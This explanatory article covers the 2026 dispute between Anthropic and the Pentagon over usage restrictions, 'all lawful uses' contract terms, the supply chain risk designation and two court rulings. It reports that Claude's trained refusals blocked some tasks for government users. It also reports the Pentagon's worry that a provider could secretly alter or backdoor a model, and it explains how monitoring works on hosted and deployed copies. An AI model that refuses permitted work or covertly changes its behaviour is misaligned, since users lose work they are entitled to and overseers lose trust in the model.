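# Disputes between governments and AI providers over terms of use and access

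## How providers and governments set the terms of AI use

Providers, the companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them, usually attach a usage policy, which is a contractual list of things the customer agrees not to do with the model. These restrictions matter more to governments than to most customers, because the law lets an army or an intelligence service do things that a provider forbids almost everyone else, such as building weapons or tracking people without their consent. Since early 2026, American officials and AI companies have argued in public and in court over who should decide whether a government can use a model in a way that the law permits but the provider forbids.

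The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin in March, describes a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War ("the Pentagon"), as the US Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. Anthropic held that Claude is not ready for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that a government wanting Claude must agree not to use it for either. The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must judge what its AI tools can safely do. Lin declined to choose between these positions, calling the matter a public policy question outside the case. She also noted that both sides agreed the Pentagon may drop Claude and find a vendor that will accept "all lawful uses".

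The government's case rests on accountability. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, Congress and the courts set the limits, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has power that voters never gave it. Anthropic defends its two restrictions on different grounds in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It bases the weapons restriction on the product's limits, saying that Claude makes mistakes and that the company has neither trained nor tested it to wage lethal warfare without human oversight. Any manufacturer might give a warning like that, and testing could in principle show whether it is right. Anthropic bases the surveillance restriction partly on a claim about the law, that AI can collect and analyse information at a scale Congress did not imagine when it wrote the existing rules. If that is correct, requiring uses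 to be lawful provides less protection than it seems to. But the Pentagon's objection is strongest here, because the company is asking the government to obey a rule that no legislature has passed.

### Who holds a contract with whom

A model usually reaches a government agency through other companies. The provider trains the model, and a cloud company supplies computers that meet the government's security rules. An integrator, such as the data-analytics contractor Palantir, builds the model into a system and sells that system to the government for the agency's staff to use.

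In November 2024, Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic did not sign its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until July 2025. The two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million, and the office gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. When Anthropic announced its agreement, it described Claude as already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir.

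The agency's contract may therefore be with the integrator, and the integrator's with the provider, so the provider's restrictions have to pass through both contracts to reach the agency. Under the commercial terms that Anthropic (2024) set for customers buying Claude through Google's cloud, the customer accepted Anthropic's use policy and promised "reasonable efforts" to hold its own users to it. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* covers people who get access through cloud companies and resellers, as well as the end users of any product that includes Claude. For the Pentagon's work, the companies running the platforms agreed to a special version of the policy. When a senior Pentagon official complained in March 2026 about Anthropic's conduct, he cited the terms of its "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

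This arrangement makes a disagreement harder to contain. A provider that wants to know how a ministry uses its model may have to ask the integrator, and the ministry may hear of the question second-hand. Pressure from the government also reaches dependent businesses, companies whose products or operations rely on a particular provider's model. Some contractors build Claude into what they sell to the government, while others only use it to write or check their code. The parties have not always agreed on whether a ban on Claude covers the second group. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), read the Pentagon's formal letter as covering only Claude's use "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts.

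### Trained refusals, monitoring and paper rules

The restrictions on an AI model are of at least three kinds, which fail in different ways. People on both sides of these disputes often speak of them as if they were one thing.

Providers build the first into the model by training it to decline certain requests, and the training also shapes its behaviour more broadly. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling from September, Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it on a written "constitution" of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. A trained refusal applies even when the contract permits the request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary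 commercial Claude, and the model declined some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency thought the limits malicious or even careless. The D.C. Circuit gave such refusals more weight, counting it in the Pentagon's favour that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once.

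Separate software can also monitor a model's inputs and outputs. On the commercial Claude, such safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene while it is happening. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. Users can also violate the policy without triggering a filter. Some security and biology researchers can apply for looser settings.

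A usage policy works only as a promise, and it can be strict or loose without any change to the model. Anthropic has loosened its policy for governments several times. In late 2025, its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed selected government bodies to do foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

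In deciding whether to make these exceptions, Anthropic weighs whether the model suits the task, what legal authority the agency has, what safeguards exist, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, and how willing it is to keep talking to Anthropic. A legislature might ask about most of these too. But the exceptions apply only if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment", so a government that accepts the arrangement leaves that decision to the company. An "all lawful uses" term, also worded "any lawful use", removes the company's discretion by letting the government use the model for anything the law permits, even if the provider's policy forbids it.

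Anthropic relies mainly on its usage policy to restrict Claude Gov, because it changed the model's trained behaviour and reduced its monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertised models that "refuse less" when handling classified material. The remaining monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block anything or alter what the model does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on the Pentagon's systems and cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with the model. If an official used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose and the model did not refuse, Anthropic would probably learn of it from a contractor or a newspaper, if at all.

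The government argues that a contract restriction matters to the Pentagon even if nobody can enforce it, because it is evidence of how the provider might behave. A company that objects to a use strongly enough to forbid it might also train its next model to refuse it, and a commander would discover this at a critical moment. This concern depends on what a provider can do to a model after delivering it.

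### Hosted models and deployed copies

Most customers use a hosted model, which means they send each request to computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls and have no copy of the model to run themselves. The provider can therefore enforce its policy directly. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to warn users it suspects of violations, or to throttle, suspend or terminate their access.

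A deployed model is a copy installed on the customer's own system, such as a classified military network. The government did not rebut evidence in the California case that Anthropic's role ends when it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The copy is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read the prompts. Anthropic also cannot push out updates as ordinary software makers do. It has to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon lets it replace the old one. Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington the same thing in an April 2026 filing, which Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarised as a denial that any "kill switch" exists.

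The Pentagon's original argument, set out in a memorandum of 2 March 2026 by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In court, the government stopped relying on that claim and made a narrower one, that because AI models are opaque, a future version might contain a harmful change that is hard to detect. Lin was unpersuaded because the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it, and the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate.

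The narrower worry is still the better one, I would say, were the matter put to an engineer.

A deployed copy of a model keeps the refusals it was trained to make. The provider cannot add more after delivery, but the customer has no way to be sure from the outside that it has found them all. In upholding Claude's exclusion, the D.C. Circuit cited restrictions trained into the model and the Pentagon's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed. Neither reason depends on the provider being able to switch the model off.

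Deployment also leaves the government dependent on providers over time. A static copy becomes outdated, and an agency that wants a current frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) has to go back to a provider for it. Only an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, frees the user from needing the provider's continuing consent, and only for the version already released.

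### What each side can do

A government has some powers that any large customer has, and others that belong only to a state.

- **Choosing another vendor.** The agency stops buying and goes elsewhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reminded Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from".
- **Writing standard contract clauses.** An agency can put the same term in every contract, so that a provider must accept it before it can sell anything. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon contracts for AI services within 180 days.
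- **Excluding a vendor as a supply chain risk.** This is a formal finding that a company's products endanger government systems, and it shuts the company out of certain contracts, including as a subcontractor. The Pentagon used two statutes with different tests against Anthropic: Section 3252 in Title 10 of the US Code, which deals with the armed forces, and Section 4713 in Title 41, which deals with public contracts.
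- **Compelling supply.** The Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, gives the president powers to direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth raised it as a way to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions.
- **Restricting exports.** The Commerce Department can issue an export-control directive, an order that limits the transfer of a technology to foreign persons or places. It did so in June 2026 for two of Anthropic's models.

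It is disputed whether the government acts as a customer or a sovereign when it excludes an AI provider. The distinction matters because judges give the government more latitude over a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer. Section 4713 calls exclusion a "covered procurement action", which suggests a buyer's choice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California viewed the Section 3252 designation, together with a government-wide ban and an order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, as an exercise of sovereign power.

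Providers have fewer options than governments. If they refuse the terms, they lose the contract, and the government can sign with a competitor. They can also threaten to withdraw service, which puts serious pressure on a customer using a hosted model but little on an agency with its own copy. In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei instead offered to help the military move to another supplier.

They can also go public, as Amodei did on 26 February 2026, in the hope that customers, legislators or voters will take their side. But publicity can count against a provider. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The California court read that as evidence of retaliation for protected speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company had refused a contract term.

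## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic became a trusted defence supplier while its usage restrictions were in force. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that vets contractors, examined the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work. The Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July, and in August Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no documented concern about supply chain risk from this period.

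The clearance does not settle the later dispute, because vetters mostly check whether a company can keep secrets, and the Pentagon's complaint was about how freely it could use the product. But the Pentagon knew about the restrictions all along. Anthropic said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, that officials did not object to the restrictions when they began using Claude Gov, and that they went on to expand their use of the model.

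### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

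The first concerns a system that, without human involvement, finds a target, decides that the conditions for attacking it are met, and fires. Anthropic's reasons, as already described, were that Claude is too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. It also told the Pentagon that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more about Americans than the official using it intended.

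Amodei and Under Secretary Michael argued over this by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, while trading draft contract language. On 15 January Amodei wrote that the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. But the company also told the California court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better models and more testing could eventually resolve an objection about reliability but not one about the company's purpose, so the Pentagon could fairly have asked which objection it was negotiating over.

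Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". There is a practical argument for that principle, besides the one about who answers to voters. Someone has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or an "autonomous" weapon in a particular case, and if those words are in a supplier's contract, the supplier has a say in what they mean. A commander could find out during an operation that the company reads them differently.

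It is unclear whether either side had a particular use in mind. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon never said it intended to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have hindered the military little at the time, and dropping them would not have meant supplying Claude for a known surveillance programme or weapon. The two sides seem to have been bargaining mainly over who would decide on such uses later.

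Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 made compromise harder by turning the Pentagon's demand in one negotiation into a rule for all its AI contracts. The rule appeared in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The legal-affairs site Lawfare traced the February confrontation to the memorandum. After it was issued, any exception Michael gave Anthropic would presumably have needed Hegseth's approval, and other providers could have asked for the same exception.

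By then the argument was also public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democratic governments, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their private emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

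### From ultimatum to designation

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave an account of the meeting that the government has not disputed. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. By her account, he did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

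He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Michael responded publicly by accusing Amodei of having a "God complex" and saying that no private company should be able to dictate the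 military's options.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He wrote that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during that time.

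Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also told everyone who did business with the military to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this last order. Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

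Civilian agencies began to comply that evening. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday 2 March, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

Michael dated his risk memorandum 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's post announcing the designation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March under both Section 3252 and Section 4713. His letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. They took effect at once and gave no factual basis for the finding. Anthropic first saw the government's reasons on 19 March, ten days after it sued in California and Washington.

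The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Claude, in a memorandum that the California court dates to 5 March and Anthropic to 6 March. All parts of the department had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, networks and procurement lists. Defence contractors also had to comply, and contracting officers had to write the ban into current and future contracts. Anthropic says that Hegseth also cancelled the July 2025 agreement.

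### The Michael memorandum

Michael's four-page memorandum is the only pre-designation analysis the government has offered. Michael was also the Pentagon's lead negotiator with Anthropic. The department's regulations assign the assessment of supply chain risk to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael told the court that reorganisations in 2025 had moved assessments of AI to his office. He described a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" that had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat", and supported this with several different kinds of claims.

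Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms that restricted the military more than the law does, and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied that it cannot veto anything on a system it has no access to. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he knew of no operation the restrictions had obstructed, and the company had proposed contract language disclaiming any veto.

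Anthropic is right that it had no way to shut the system off, but a department that honors its contracts would still have to stop before a forbidden use, so the restrictions did limit the Pentagon in two areas. Whether that makes Anthropic a security risk is a separate question, and most contracts restrict the buyer in some way.

According to the memorandum, Anthropic had asserted in the negotiations that it should have "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael explained this claim in a sworn declaration on 24 March. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic denies ever asking for any approval role.

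The dispute may be over how to describe a single proposal, though the only account of what was said on 4 December is Michael's. Judge Lin read the episode as an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations. For Anthropic, allowing exceptions on request is more generous than a flat ban, but an officer who would have to telephone a supplier before acting could well see it as asking permission.

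**Interference during an operation.** The government's most alarming claim, which it later dropped in California, was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation. Michael thought Anthropic might do this, perhaps through hidden "backdoors", if the military crossed one of the company's "redlines". Anthropic replied that it cannot access a deployed copy of Claude. On 17 March Michael still called such interference "reasonably likely", but his declaration a week later no longer made the claim.

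In Washington, however, Michael submitted a further declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models even after delivery. One was through Anthropic engineers with security clearances who have access to a deployed model. Anthropic replied that these engineers get access only with the Pentagon's permission and work under its supervision. The remaining risk is an ordinary insider risk, which the Pentagon can reduce by refusing access.

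Michael also wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that nobody can fully inspect them, and that Claude could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic answered that all large language models are opaque and that an installed copy does not change on its own. It responded to a concern about the foreign nationals it employs by pointing out that other leading AI companies employ them too.

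The reply about drift seems conclusive for a static copy. The reply about opacity is less complete, because the Pentagon could say that it accepts opaque products only from suppliers it trusts. The argument would then depend on why it had stopped trusting Anthropic.

**Hostility in the press.** Michael responded partly that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own public relations. The company says it was defending its position against public attacks by the department, and the record shows that officials also spoke to the press. In court, Michael also cited a message to staff in which Amodei was scathing about the Pentagon and its new deal with OpenAI. But the news site The Information published that message on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and nothing indicates that he knew of it when he signed.

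Michael's last complaint was that "during a time of active military operations" Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that the company's existing terms clearly allowed. He later said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had raised the question with a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. Lin did not identify the operation. Axios had reported in February that the military used Claude in the US intervention in Venezuela.

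Anthropic says Amodei told the Pentagon before the February posts that the company did not object to the use. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to prevent it. The government's record also does not show what the executive was asking, which could have been whether Claude was capable of the task or whether the task was right. The D.C. Circuit described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

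This claim best supports the government's practical argument. A supplier's executive raised a question about a live operation, which reached the Pentagon through a third company. But the incident is hard to give much weight to without knowing what the executive said. Suppliers also need to be able to ask whether a customer is using their product for something it does badly.

### Essential and dangerous at the same time

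On 24 February Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. Three days later he ordered the company excluded as a danger to national security. Lin thought the two positions were inconsistent, because compelling a company under the Defense Production Act implies that the government needs it.

How serious the inconsistency is depends on what the Pentagon feared. If it feared sabotage, forcing Anthropic to supply its models would have increased the risk, because the military would have installed models trained by a company with a grievance. If it feared the restrictions themselves and disputes over what they covered, forcing Anthropic to supply models on the Pentagon's terms would have removed at least the contractual restrictions. Hegseth could say that he offered two solutions to the same problem, and that excluding Anthropic was the milder one because the company could keep its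 principles and sell to other customers.

The government could also argue that an unreliable supplier is more dangerous when the military depends on its product, because a refusal at the wrong moment can do more harm. That dependence would also explain the six-month phase-out, since removing Claude from working systems overnight would have carried its own risks. Anthropic objects that if the department could tolerate the alleged danger for six months, it could have taken 30 days to hear the company's side first.

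Outside the Pentagon, the government's supporters have generally emphasized uncertainty about whether the military can rely on Anthropic's technology more than the risk of sabotage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces unsure what they can count on. Two appeals court judges raised a related concern in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

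The government has given conflicting accounts of the dispute. In March it told the California court that none of the measures would have followed if Anthropic had accepted the contract term. That fits a dispute about restrictions and makes the threat to compel supply understandable. In later filings there, the government said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, signing the contract could not have made Claude safe, and it is difficult to see why Hegseth demanded that Anthropic sign or considered compelling supply. Anthropic also argues that a real saboteur would have signed quietly and kept its place in the supply chain.

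Based on Michael's account of a risk that grew over time, the government could also reply that the danger had not yet fully developed on 24 February. But the main new event between the meeting and the posts was Amodei's public refusal. The two courts later disagreed on whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal itself or to the fact that it was public.

### Talks, Mythos and the removal of Claude

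Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had called Anthropic a hostile party on 2 March, emailed Amodei about the company's latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Hegseth's letters arrived later that day.

Amodei then said publicly that the two sides had been having productive conversations about working together within the two restrictions, and about a smooth handover if that failed. On 6 March, Fortune (2026) reported Michael's reply on X that there was "no active" negotiation. Michael's email weakens the government's claim of danger, since few officials would hurry to sign a contract with a suspected saboteur. It is more consistent with a dispute that better wording could have resolved. A defender of the Pentagon might respond that negotiators often keep talking while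 their superiors apply pressure, although the law describes a designation as a protection against risk, not a bargaining tool.

A month later other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. News organisations reported around this time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started to deploy the model.

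The government gave the California court no evidence to explain these contacts. It could perhaps argue that using Mythos to look for software flaws is less risky than building a model into combat systems. But that argument would support a narrower ban than Hegseth's, which covered every Anthropic product the law let him exclude.

The White House did not resolve the conflict either. In late April, the Indian news site ThePrint described a White House memo that addressed some of each side's concerns but did not lift the designation. Axios had reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies "get around" the designation. When asked where the White House stood on Anthropic, an official pointed to Trump's post of 27 February.

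The Pentagon meanwhile kept removing Claude. In March, Lin had blocked the February orders and the Section 3252 designation, but she left the department free to move to other providers by lawful means. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A week later, Michael wrote that the company "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His statement may have been consistent with her ruling, because the Section 4713 designation was outside her case and still stood. That designation covered subcontractors as well as the Pentagon's own purchases.

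The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The removal extended to Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. The Pentagon therefore met the deadline or missed it by about a month at most, which suggests that it could replace even a deeply embedded model once it had decided to.

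The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges had not yet ruled on the request, and the designation remained in force.

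## Two courts and two rulings on the blacklisting

Hegseth signed the designation under two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. A company excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review the exclusion. Anthropic could challenge the Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on when judges may set aside an agency's decision. Lawfare reported that Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California.

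The California suit also covered Trump's instruction to every federal agency and Hegseth's instruction to military contractors, which were outside the Washington case. Neither court could therefore decide the whole dispute. Anthropic won in California but was still shut out of Pentagon work.

### How the two statutes define the risk

Congress wrote Section 3252 into the defence authorisation act for 2011 because senators feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to foreign attack. Lawfare connects the law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

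Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on the system or to deny, disrupt or degrade its use. Congress used much the same language in Section 4713 in 2018, but there the risk can come from "any person", the harmful acts also include extracting data, and "otherwise manipulate" replaces "otherwise subvert".

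| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Harmful acts | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
| What needs protection | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
| Findings the official must make | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings |
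| Warning to the company | None in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Reach of the exclusion | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Where the company can sue | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |

Section 3252 gives the company no hearing, so the main safeguards are inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials and put his findings in writing. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

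Section 4713 covers more people and products, but it gives the company more protection at the start. An agency head who skips the advance notice in an emergency must provide it "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The exclusions under both laws apply to government work, and neither law lets a defence secretary forbid contractors from buying Claude for unrelated business.

### Judge Lin's judgment

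On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A judge grants summary judgment, without a trial, when the parties don't really dispute the facts that matter. Some of Judge Lin's most damaging findings therefore rest on evidence that the government chose not to contest, including Anthropic's account of how its models work on Pentagon systems.

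A company claiming retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, relying on Supreme Court decisions that treat bargaining with the government as speech when the subject is of public concern. She thought limits on how the state may use AI were an obvious example of such a subject. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, so most of the argument was about motive.

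Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without recording a supply chain concern, and that Hegseth first raised a designation after the press had reported the dispute. In his social media post, Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" and announced the punishment before his department had begun the formal process. Lin thought this timing made little sense unless he meant to make a public example of the company. Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, and that officials who resented the company's speech would probably not have kept negotiating. Lin thought the continued talks showed instead that the Pentagon was probably not punishing the company for its bargaining position, since it was still willing to sign a contract.

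Lin gave the timing too much weight. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon's demand, so a reaction the next day could have been to either. She also read "strong-arm", a word used in both posts, as a complaint about public pressure. But Trump's sentence goes on to accuse Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service", which is a complaint about the contract.

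Michael's memorandum supports her better, because it lists the company's conduct in the press separately from its contract terms and says that this conduct raised the risk. The breadth of the measures also supports her, since stopping a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business does nothing about a clause in a Pentagon agreement.

When a government acts as an employer or customer, courts can apply a looser test that weighs its interests against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this test did not apply because a government-wide ban combined with a boycott by contractors goes well beyond ending a contract. She also applied the test in case it did govern, and reached the same result. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

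**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment protects a company's reputation when the government damages it and also takes away a legal right or status. Lin found that Hegseth had damaged Anthropic's reputation by labelling it a national security risk, and that the company had lost its right to compete for federal work. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue as proof that the label had done no harm, but the growth came after Lin blocked the measures in March.

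Lin relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The appeals court held that officials must notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond before applying such a label, unless they can show a particular need for speed. Lin saw no reason to treat Section 3252 differently.

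Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed copy of Claude. A hearing might have made a difference, because the company could have explained within days that it had no access to deployed copies. Lin also saw no emergency in the possibility that a future model would be tainted, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. She accepted that officials will often be able to use Section 3252 without warning, for instance against a foreign group with no due process rights.

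Lin rejected Michael's claim that an "operational veto" met the legal definition, because she read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts. On that reading, a supplier that openly states its conditions and refuses to drop them falls outside the definition, even if its refusal inconveniences the buyer.

The government argued that a company so hostile might sabotage its models, but conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its argument therefore depended on whether the company could be trusted. Lin found nothing linking a stubborn negotiating position, or one executive's question about a military operation, to a plan to sabotage software. She wrote that the limits in the statute would mean nothing if distrust of a difficult supplier were enough.

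Hegseth stated in his papers that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he did not discuss any. He also discussed none in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. The risk assessment came from the wrong under secretary, who was also the person negotiating with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that the missing steps were the main safeguards Congress had provided, and that fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

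She also thought the official reasons were a pretext. Michael produced his analysis one working day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. The government cited a Supreme Court decision that allows an official to start with a preference, but in that case the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

The ban on contractors' other dealings was the easiest part of the case, since the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers argued that nobody should take the post literally, because Hegseth plainly lacked the power to issue such an order. Lin thought this reasoning was backwards, because it would let officials avoid review of any order they had no authority to issue. Hegseth could also enforce the ban quietly, by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it. In March the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it.

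### What the government won in California

Lin rejected Anthropic's further argument that the president had no authority, under any statute or the Constitution, to order every agency to stop using the company's products. She held that Anthropic's passing mention of several procurement laws did not show that Trump had exceeded whatever background constitutional authority he has over the agencies. She objected to his order because it punished speech and came without due process, but she did not hold that a president can never tell agencies to stop buying from a company.

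Anthropic also sued under a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. It won this claim against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the GSA. It lost against five, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because the records showed only interim steps. It also lost against four bodies, including the Federal Reserve's board, which Anthropic admitted had done nothing.

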